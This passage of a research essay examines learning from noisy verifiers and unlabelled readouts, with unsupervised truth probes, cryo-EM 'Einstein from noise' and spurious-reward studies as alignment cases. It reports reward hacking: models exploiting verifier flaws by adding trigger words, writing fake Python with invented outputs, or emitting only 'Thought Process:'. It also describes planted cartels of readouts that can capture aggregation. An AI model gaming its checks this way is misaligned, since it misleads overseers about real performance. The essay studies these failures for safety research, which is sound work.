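| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
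| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In the theory, noise affects only the speed of learning, so reaching the same accuracy at a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. The experiments were too short to confirm that the final accuracy is the same.

The threshold varies by model and task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answer keys in mathematics and science, but were already doing worse at 50% on problems about graphs.

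Some of the more optimistic results came from faulty data. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked training sets whose labels were supposedly all wrong and found that some were correct. Models trained on labels that really were wrong did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data, and real human errors in a database task reduced performance by 5–12%.

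The kind of wrong label matters too. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) made labels wrong by changing the numbers at random. Training still went well with 60% of labels wrong, but with 90% wrong it did worse than training on a single correct example. The model would seldom give the same random wrong number as its answer, so these labels mostly just left it without a reward. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

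### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors only delayed this improvement.

Systematically rejecting correct answers also only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. One model stalled at about 64% accuracy when the verifier also accepted every answer containing "Certainly", because the model could earn the full reward just by including the word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write something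 like a Python program with an invented output, which was always rewarded but almost always wrong.

J was never negative in these runs, since the verifier accepted every correct answer. Suppose a model's ordinary answers are right 20% of the time, and 10% of all its answers contain fake code that is always wrong. If the verifier accepts the fake code, J starts at about 0.88, which suggests a good verifier. But an ordinary answer gets an average reward of 0.2 and fake code gets 1, so training favours the fake code. Rad and colleagues' threshold assumes that a verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer, but this one accepts fake code and rejects other wrong answers.

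The same assumption explains why random errors are survivable. If the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, then

average reward = false-positive rate + J × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it isn't)

As long as J is positive, no wrong answer can receive a higher average reward than a correct one. Someone who knows both error rates can remove the distortion by subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects rewards for the two rates and reports better results. But when the errors depend on the answer itself, subtracting one average rate from every reward doesn't change how much the exploitable wrong answers are rewarded relative to other answers.

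Real verifiers have exploitable errors of this kind. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model served as the verifier and tended to accept answers that began as if to explain their reasoning. After training, 94% of the answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But a faulty verifier doesn't always ruin training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tests that naturally let some wrong programs through, and the share of wrong programs that earned rewards didn't grow in any of them. In one run, though, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks, which wasn't visible in the overall averages.

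The experiments with random labels are less encouraging for averages over readouts than they look, because each new example in them has its own random error. An error that many readouts share is more like the reward for "python", which stays the same no matter how often the model receives it.

Occasional ground truth during training can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some of the training steps. One step in ten was enough to get models past most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. These checks worked because they applied to the answers the model was giving at the time, including those that exploited the verifier. QACI's AI returns one action and halts, so people would have to supply their judgements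 before seeing which actions the search ranks highly.

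## Finding informative readouts from their agreement alone

Even if people can't supply any correct answers, comparing the readouts' scores gives evidence about which readouts are informative. Two readouts that track the same values will agree more often than chance, while two meaningless readouts with independent errors won't. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1970s to estimate how reliable different sources are.

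Suppose three sources, A, B and C, answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 66%. Let a source's edge be the share of questions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. If the sources err independently, the rate at which two of them agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, equals the product of their edges:

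- edge of A × edge of B = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48
- edge of A × edge of C = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24
- edge of B × edge of C = 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32

The square of A's edge is therefore 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36, so A's edge is 0.6 and A is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 70% for C.

The numbers fit equally well if all three edges are negative, with A right 20% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. This is the mirror image from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and no amount of agreement can rule it out. Determining the overall sign requires outside knowledge, for example that most of the sources do better than chance.

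The calculation also fails badly if the sources share errors. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, while B and C are copies of a single source that is right 60% of the time. B and C then agree on every question, and A agrees with each of them on 56% of questions. From these rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and only 56% for A.

### From three sources to many

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979, for doctors who give conflicting assessments of the same patients. It starts from a guess at the right answers, usually the majority opinion, and estimates each doctor's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to doctors who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The result depends on the starting guess, and the method can settle on a poor solution.

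Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a way to avoid the guess. Code each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and compute the covariance of every pair of sources, which measures how far their answers rise and fall together. If the sources err independently, the covariance of sources i and j is

(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

where πᵢ is source i's accuracy, averaged over questions with the answer yes and questions with the answer no, and b is the difference between the shares of the two kinds of question. A table of such products has a single underlying pattern, its leading eigenvector, and each source's entry in that pattern is proportional to its edge. The entries rank the sources and also serve as weights for combining their answers.

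In simulations with 100 sources, whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 80%, and 600 unlabelled questions, the most accurate source had the largest entry at least 80% of the time and was among the top five more than 99% of the time. Parisi and colleagues also tried 33 machine-learning algorithms on 17 real datasets. On some of these, many algorithms made identical errors, but Dawid and Skene's method still did at least as well starting from the new weights as from the majority opinion.

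Data programming, which Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to short programs. A user writes rules such as "mark an email as spam if it mentions a prize" instead of labelling thousands of emails by hand. The method estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, combines their votes into probable labels, and trains a model on those labels. Snorkel is the best-known software for this. Users can inspect and rewrite a rule that works badly, but nobody could do this for a million readouts.

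### Weaver

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use weak supervision to choose among a language model's answers. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 verifiers, some of them reward models and some of them language models that they prompted to act as judges. It turns every score into a vote to accept or reject, and discards the verifiers that seem least useful. For each pair of verifiers, it then uses the equation

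chance that both accept = c × a₁a₂ + (1 − c) × b₁b₂

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a₁ and a₂ are the verifiers' true-positive rates, and b₁ and b₂ are their false-positive rates. Weaver looks for the rates that best reproduce how often all the pairs agree, and uses them to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives the average share of questions answered correctly:

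| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The plain average hardly improved on taking the first answer, while Weaver closed most of the gap to a perfect verifier. Weaver does use some labels, because it takes c from a labelled 1% of the data, about five to ten questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, which seems to require more labels because they sorted the questions by the share of answers that were correct.

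The equation assumes that verifiers err independently once we know whether an answer is correct. That is doubtful for language models, which often make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less as they added more, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver's task was still much easier than finding a few informative readouts among a million, because people had built all its verifiers to recognise good answers.

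### When most sources are guessing

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) studies a harder case, in which most sources are uninformative. The sources are workers paid a few cents for each small online task. In the paper's "spammer-hammer" model, a share q of the workers are hammers, who answer every question correctly, and the rest are spammers, who answer at random to collect the fee.

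Their algorithm starts by giving all workers roughly equal weight. It adds up the weighted answers to each question, raises the weight of workers who agree with the totals and lowers the weight of those who don't, and repeats. If ℓ workers answer each question and each worker answers r questions, the algorithm has a sharp threshold at

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1

Above the threshold, more rounds improve the answers, and the algorithm does much better than a majority vote. Below it, each round adds more noise than signal, and Karger and colleagues found it best to stop after one round, which is essentially a majority vote. In their experiments, other algorithms behaved similarly, including ones like Dawid and Skene's. If 10% of workers are hammers and 11 workers answer each question, each worker has to answer at least 12 questions for the algorithm to be above the threshold.

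Above the threshold, the algorithm can need far fewer workers than a majority vote. Suppose only 1% of workers are hammers and we want 99% of the answers to be right. A majority vote needs about 54,000 workers per question. Any method needs at least about 390, because with fewer, too many questions would reach no hammer. Karger and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs only a constant multiple of the smallest possible number, however rare the hammers are.

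To settle the overall sign, they also assume that workers do better than chance on average. One justification they offer is to define the right answer as whatever most of the crowd believes. This may be reasonable for questions such as whether a picture is suitable for children, but it doesn't help when nearly all the readouts are meaningless, because their majority answer then reflects no shared belief.

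Readouts are easier to work with than crowds in one respect. If people can run a readout at all, they can test it on as many actions as they like. Crowd workers, by contrast, are anonymous and leave after one batch, which is why Karger and colleagues find little benefit in choosing later questions based on earlier answers.

### Ten readouts in a million

Suppose all N readouts score all M actions, and k of the readouts are informative. Each informative readout's score is the action's true value plus independent noise. Let ρ be the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the noise. The standard tool for finding what readouts have in common is principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the weighted combination of readouts that varies most from action to action. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance problem, because the shared signal produces one unusually large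 value, a spike, among the many that noise produces. In a large set, the spike stands out if

kρ > √(N/M)

Karger and colleagues' threshold gives the same condition for yes-or-no answers, with the square of an informative readout's edge replacing ρ. But their theorem covers only cases where each worker answers a small fraction of the questions.

The term on the right accounts for the patterns that random scores produce by chance. With few actions, some weighted combination of meaningless readouts will vary a great deal by luck. More actions make this less likely, and they don't need labels. For a million readouts, the table gives the number of informative ones above which the spike stands out. The last column gives the number at which the signal in a plain average is as large as the noise.

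| ρ | 10,000 actions | 1 million actions | 100 million actions | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 32,000 |

With a million readouts, a million actions and a ρ of 0.1, just over 10 informative readouts are enough in theory, instead of thousands.

With exactly 10 informative readouts the pattern is still useless, but it improves quickly as their number grows. With 20, PCA gives each informative readout about 200 times the typical weight of a meaningless one, so they are easy to pick out, and we can average only their scores. If the actions' true values follow a bell curve, the best of a million actions is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The action that scores highest on the average of those 20 readouts is about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, while the one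 that scores highest on the average of all million readouts is only about 0.03 above it, hardly better than a random choice.

When ρ is 0.1, comparing the readouts two at a time works even better. Two informative readouts have a correlation of about 0.09. A million independent readouts form 500 billion pairs, and the largest chance correlation among those pairs over a million actions is only about 0.007. So two informative readouts would stand out clearly even if they were the only ones.

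### The strongest group wins

These methods find readouts that agree, whatever they agree about. With a million unlabelled actions, they will also find any meaningless readouts that share a preference. In the last example, the 20 informative readouts have a strength, kρ, of 2. Four identical copies of one meaningless program have a strength of 3, so PCA would rank them higher. Exact copies are easy to remove, but a group of different programs that all track the same irrelevant thing, such as a fly, is not.

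Parisi and colleagues prove a version of this for what they call a cartel, a group of sources that try to give the same false answers. If the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth, the strength of each group, cartel or honest, is proportional to the sum of its members' squared edges. A cartel member's edge measures how well it follows the cartel. With enough questions, their method ignores the cartel if the honest group is stronger. In simulations where the cartel made up 20% of the sources, the method was still nearly perfect and much more accurate than a majority vote.

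But if the cartel is stronger, the method ignores the honest sources instead. Suppose 50 honest sources are each right 80% of the time, and 20 cartel members always give the cartel's answer. The honest group's strength is 50 × 0.36 = 18, and the cartel's is 20. Parisi and colleagues' method would adopt the cartel's answers and be right half the time, while a majority vote of all 70 would be right about 98% of the time. An attacker can make planted readouts agree perfectly, but informative readouts agree only as far as they are accurate.

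Informative readouts might also split into several groups. The post *value learning in the absence of ground truth* argues that people have no fixed set of values for an AI to recover, because what they value changes with small details of the situation. For instance, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. If 20 informative readouts split into four groups of five that track different values, each group has only a quarter of the original strength.

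One way around this is to keep a list of groups, as in list-decodable learning, and use a few known judgements to choose among them. Parisi and colleagues conjecture that each independent cartel adds one more pattern to the table of covariances, so several groups could be detected at once. With a ρ of 0.1, a single informative readout agrees with the true values on about 60% of comparisons between two actions, but the average of 20 agrees on about 80%. By the formula for known judgements, choosing the right one of 1,000 groups takes about 150 judgements, compared with 2,800 for testing a million readouts one by one. If only the sign of the right group were in doubt, 11 judgements would determine it with about 99% reliability.

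This combination is much more promising than a plain average, at least for readouts that people can run, which excludes QACI's. It still can't distinguish a group of readouts that reads values from one that gives the same answers in every familiar case.

### Looking for truth inside a language model

Language models provide a practical test of these methods. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a single score, such as the probability that a statement is true. Every possible probe is a candidate readout, and most have nothing to do with truth.

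Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 to find a probe for truth without any labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then adjusts the activations so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves make no difference on average, and looks for a probe that minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

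where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the yes text and the no text. The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything. On ten datasets, CCS did better than simply asking the model.

Burns and colleagues hoped that few things in a language model other than knowledge would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in the same way. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with more than ten words, and the reverse for the others. Both terms are then zero for every question, so this probe gets a perfect score.

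A second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its score. The change replaces p₊ with 1 − p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₋ on each question where the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. (The proof uses a slightly corrected version of the formula that treats high and low probabilities alike.) These theorems don't show which probe CCS will find in practice, or that a simple probe can compute every such property.

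Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distractions to see what CCS would find. They used film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and repeated each search from 50 random starting points. When they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the reviews and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. Many CCS probes instead identified which word had been added, with 100% accuracy. PCA and a clustering method also mostly found the added word.

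A more realistic distraction had much the same effect. The researchers inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. In another test, the text explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers for companies and right answers for everything else, so a few checks on other topics would not have revealed the problem.

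CCS and PCA also gave similar answers in these experiments, although PCA does not use consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A probe scores well on CCS when its outputs for the two texts in a pair are large and opposite. This also makes the difference between the outputs vary a lot across questions, which is what PCA selects for. So CCS also tends to find the strongest pattern.

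### Removing a distraction

Laurito and colleagues suggest that the distracting word doesn't cancel when the probe compares the two texts of a pair, even though it is the same in both. They reason that a model can also represent combinations, such as a text that says the review is positive and ends in "Banana", and that these combinations differ between the two texts.

Their remedy is to average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which should remove any information about which one is true. They then sort the pairs into clusters by what remains, such as the added word, and adjust the activations separately within each cluster. In tests with the model Mistral-7B, this recovered much of the lost accuracy:

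| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had, especially from Alice's opinion. Their remedy, clustering, didn't help when the model's answers depended on whom it was imitating. On a set of true and false claims, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced a careful professor. With clustering, it was right 65% and 76% of the time.

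The method works because the two texts of a pair have opposite truth values but share the same distraction. A similar remedy for readouts of values would require pairs of actions that differ in how good they are and in nothing else a readout might track.

As another solution, Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent.

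### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across questions as well as within them. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of statements as true or false and gives the set a score:

U = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

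where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise U. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of CCS and of models trained on external labels. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the external labels came from one crowdworker per comparison, and the test used the majority opinion of four people.

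| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The method can also elicit abilities that people lack. ICM was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, as was training on correct labels, while human judges were 60% accurate. Wen and colleagues then trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that used only ICM labels. That version scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

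These results are impressive for a method without outside labels, but they depend on the model already having the right concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A person's unusual values would presumably be just as hard for ICM to find.

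*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It shows that ICM, debate between models and several related methods all maximise, exactly or approximately, the joint probability that the original model gives to a whole set of its answers. This is the same as choosing the set with the shortest description, with length defined by the model itself. The methods therefore use a kind of simplicity prior learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which "helpful" has a short description. QACI's simplicity weights are not learned from human writing, so a concept that people find natural could have a very long description under them.

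### Harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test data make these methods look too good. In most of those data, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and found that none of the methods they tested was reliable, including CCS, PCA, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and probes trained on easy labelled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger.

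More prominent distractions reduced accuracy more. When a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers also tested whether the methods could identify which political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

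They also tried averaging, with some ensembles combining 128 or 256 probes, either random or the leading patterns from PCA. One rule added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, so that the probes wouldn't cancel out. This is close to averaging readouts, with agreement setting their signs. Ensembles of PCA patterns were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning, but ensembles didn't overcome the problems consistently.

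Rare failures were also hard to detect. The methods had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after seeing unlabelled examples that were at least 99% harmless. A random ranking would put a harmless sequence above a malicious one half the time. No method that learned from the unlabelled examples did so more than 75% of the time. The probe trained on easy questions reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with a smaller one.

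The result most relevant to values came from mixing maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the political claims, which have no agreed answer, but the scores for the political claims were almost as spread out as those for the maths. Confident scores are therefore not evidence that a method has found a right answer, or even that one exists. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody can check the answers, such a failure may go unnoticed until it is catastrophic.

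## Tests that would show the signal has been lost

Every average over readouts has a highest-scoring action, even an average made entirely of noise. A sensible-looking action isn't enough reason to trust the method, because structural biologists and machine-learning researchers have both obtained sensible-looking results from pure noise.

### Einstein from noise

*Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reproduces a picture of Albert Einstein made from 1,000 images of white noise. A computer shifted each image to the position where it best matched a photograph of Einstein, then averaged them all.

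Averaging the images without shifting them would produce an even grey, because random light and dark pixels cancel. But the computer shifts each image to the position where its light and dark areas best match those of the photograph. Each image then has a slight chance resemblance to the same photograph, and these resemblances add up in the average.

Suppose each image is 10,000 pixels of pure noise, shifted to whichever of 10,000 positions best matches an idealised portrait whose shifted copies don't resemble each other. The best of 10,000 chance matches is typically 3.85 standard deviations above zero. (A wide search over actions finds the same kind of luck.) Averaging more images preserves this match but shrinks the rest of the noise, so the false portrait becomes clearer. The correlation between the average and the portrait is about 0.36 with 100 images, 0.77 with 1,000 and 0.97 with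 10,000.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, explain why the result looks like the photograph. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, and the phases largely determine edges and outlines. They prove that the average's phases converge to the photograph's when the noise is independent at each pixel and follows a bell curve. The squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of images. The strengths generally don't match, so the result is a distorted copy. With some other kinds of noise, the phases never fully converge, but the average still resembles the photograph to some degree.

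The computer can also repeat the process, using each average as the next template. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to a method of this kind. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) study sets of points that a computer rotates to fit a template. They find that a faint true signal barely changes the false structure. If the template is varied enough, the signal's effect on the expected average grows only with the square of its strength, so a signal a tenth as strong has about a hundredth of the effect.

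This problem was central to a dispute in cryo-electron microscopy, where researchers freeze many copies of a molecule, image them with a weak electron beam, and combine thousands of very noisy images. In 2013 Youdong Mao and colleagues published a structure for the spike protein of HIV with a cavity at its centre. Critics questioned whether the images contained the protein. Richard Henderson explained how selecting images with a template can produce convincing structures from noise, and Marin van Heel demonstrated this with random images. Mao and colleagues defended their structure. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) described a rival study that found three helices instead of a cavity, and two later studies that seemed to support the rival study. The Scientist reported on three papers whose similar structures contradicted the cavity. These papers are good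 evidence that the cavity model was wrong, but they don't prove that noise produced it.

Researchers now commonly divide their images into two halves and build a structure from each half separately, since noise should differ between the halves. Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis*, argue that this "gold standard" doesn't fully protect against overfitting. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, replace the fine detail in the original images with noise and run the whole procedure again. Any fine detail on which the two halves then agree must come from the processing. If the halves have a correlation of f in the normal run and f₀ in the run with substituted noise, the corrected figure is

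(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

When f is 0.5 and f₀ is 0.2, it is 0.375. Chen and colleagues observed that many researchers were reluctant to use the main safeguards because these gave less impressive estimates of resolution.

Noise can also produce false structure at an earlier stage, when a computer uses a template to decide which parts of an image contain a molecule. *Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2025) analyses this case, and something similar could happen with readouts. Suppose a million readouts answer 20 questions about values by coin flip, and someone keeps those that give the expected answer at least 15 times. About 20,700 will pass. On each question, about 77% of them will give the expected answer, so their majority will look reasonable, but on a new question it will be right only half the time.

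### Random rewards that raised test scores

According to Rad and colleagues' theory of unreliable verifiers, a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often should teach a language model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a striking exception. Before training, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions. They then trained it with several kinds of reward:

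| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. A researcher who tried a new reward on this model and saw a 20-point gain could easily have credited the reward. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that train with few or no labels, and found that both worked well on Qwen models but often did nothing for other models. Random and incorrect rewards also mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

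Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified a behavior the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run any. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening lowered a Llama model's score by more than 20 points.

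Random rewards push the model in every direction equally, so their effects should cancel on average. But the training method limits how much the probability of each piece of text can change in one update. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, while a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues suggest that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed the limit, the reliable gain from random rewards disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

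Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It could complete none of the problems in a newer set. Wu and colleagues then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's ability.

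In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the trained model's recall of memorized answers to its middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken this recall by adjusting particular neurons there. They found no such pattern in Llama or OLMo.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They prove that the limit on updates has too small an effect to teach the model anything useful, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. The Llama result is the stronger evidence against memorisation, because QwQ also comes from the Qwen team. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had measured them.

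Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. Memorisation explains the results on Qwen well, since the gains mostly vanished on problems the model couldn't have seen. In Shao and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than correct answers changed scores by from −0.4 to 4.5 points. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues say such gains don't necessarily reflect a real improvement in ability.

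Training reward can be just as misleading. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that a Llama model's rewards on math problems rose in nearly the same way no matter how many labels were wrong, because the model was learning to fit the wrong answers.

### Five tests for an average over readouts

A *null control*, such as one that uses random rewards, reruns the whole procedure with the true signal removed. For readouts, people would keep the programs, the weights and the search over actions, but replace the information about human values with something unrelated. If the same action wins again with everything else unchanged, its win was probably due to noise. People can also replace all the other data that the readouts might read, and repeat this many times. If the real winning score is higher than those in 99 such reruns, noise alone had only about a 1% chance of producing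 that result. If one action keeps winning the reruns, the meaningless readouts share a bias toward it.

A null control does not work if it still contains some of the signal. In the example with 20 questions, replacing the readouts' answers after selecting the 20,700 would not show the effect of the selection, so the rerun has to replace the answers first and then repeat the selection.

A *planted signal* tests how strong a real signal would have to be to survive the noise. Testers pick an action at random and add readouts that favour it until it wins. With a million readouts, a million actions and independent errors, about 3,000 added readouts should be enough. If it takes 200,000, the errors are probably correlated. The test can't show that a real signal is present, and it will underestimate how many real readouts are needed if the planted ones are stronger or more consistent than real ones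 would be.

Testing several strengths also shows whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong labels in language model training and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, with measurable losses at 20–30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found little loss up to 30% in most cases. An experiment at one noise level could have supported either conclusion.

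*Split-half agreement* compares the scores from two random halves of the readouts. Let S be the variance, across actions, of whatever the readouts have in common, and V the variance of a single readout's independent noise. With N readouts in total, each half has N/2, so the noise in its average has a variance of 2V/N. The expected correlation between the halves is

S / (S + 2V/N)

Low agreement between the halves means that most of the variation in the scores is noise, but high agreement can come from shared errors instead of signal. If 1,000 of a million readouts are perfectly informative and the rest are independent noise with the same variance, the halves have a correlation of about 0.33. If none are informative but their errors have an average correlation of 0.0001, the halves have a correlation of about 0.98. Two halves of the noise images would also agree if the computer aligned both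 to the same portrait. Their correlation would be about 0.43 with 1,000 images and about 0.99 with 100,000.

Near-copies of one program can also fall into both halves, so each family of programs should stay in one half. A signal about only one action in a million barely affects the correlation across all of them. Checking whether both halves choose the same action would be better, but each half has only half the data. With 3,000 informative readouts, the full set finds the right action about 65% of the time, and each half only about 12% of the time.

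Another test follows the *winning margin*, here the winner's lead over the average action, as the number of readouts grows. The table assumes a million actions and scores between 0 and 1, as in the earlier calculations:

| Readouts | Independent noise only | 1% informative, independent noise | Noise with a correlation of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 1 million | 0.0014 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
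| 100 million | 0.00014 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

A margin that keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readouts is a sign of pure noise. If the margin levels off, the cause could be a signal or an error the readouts share. Under a simplicity prior, it may also level off because longer programs have too little weight to change it.

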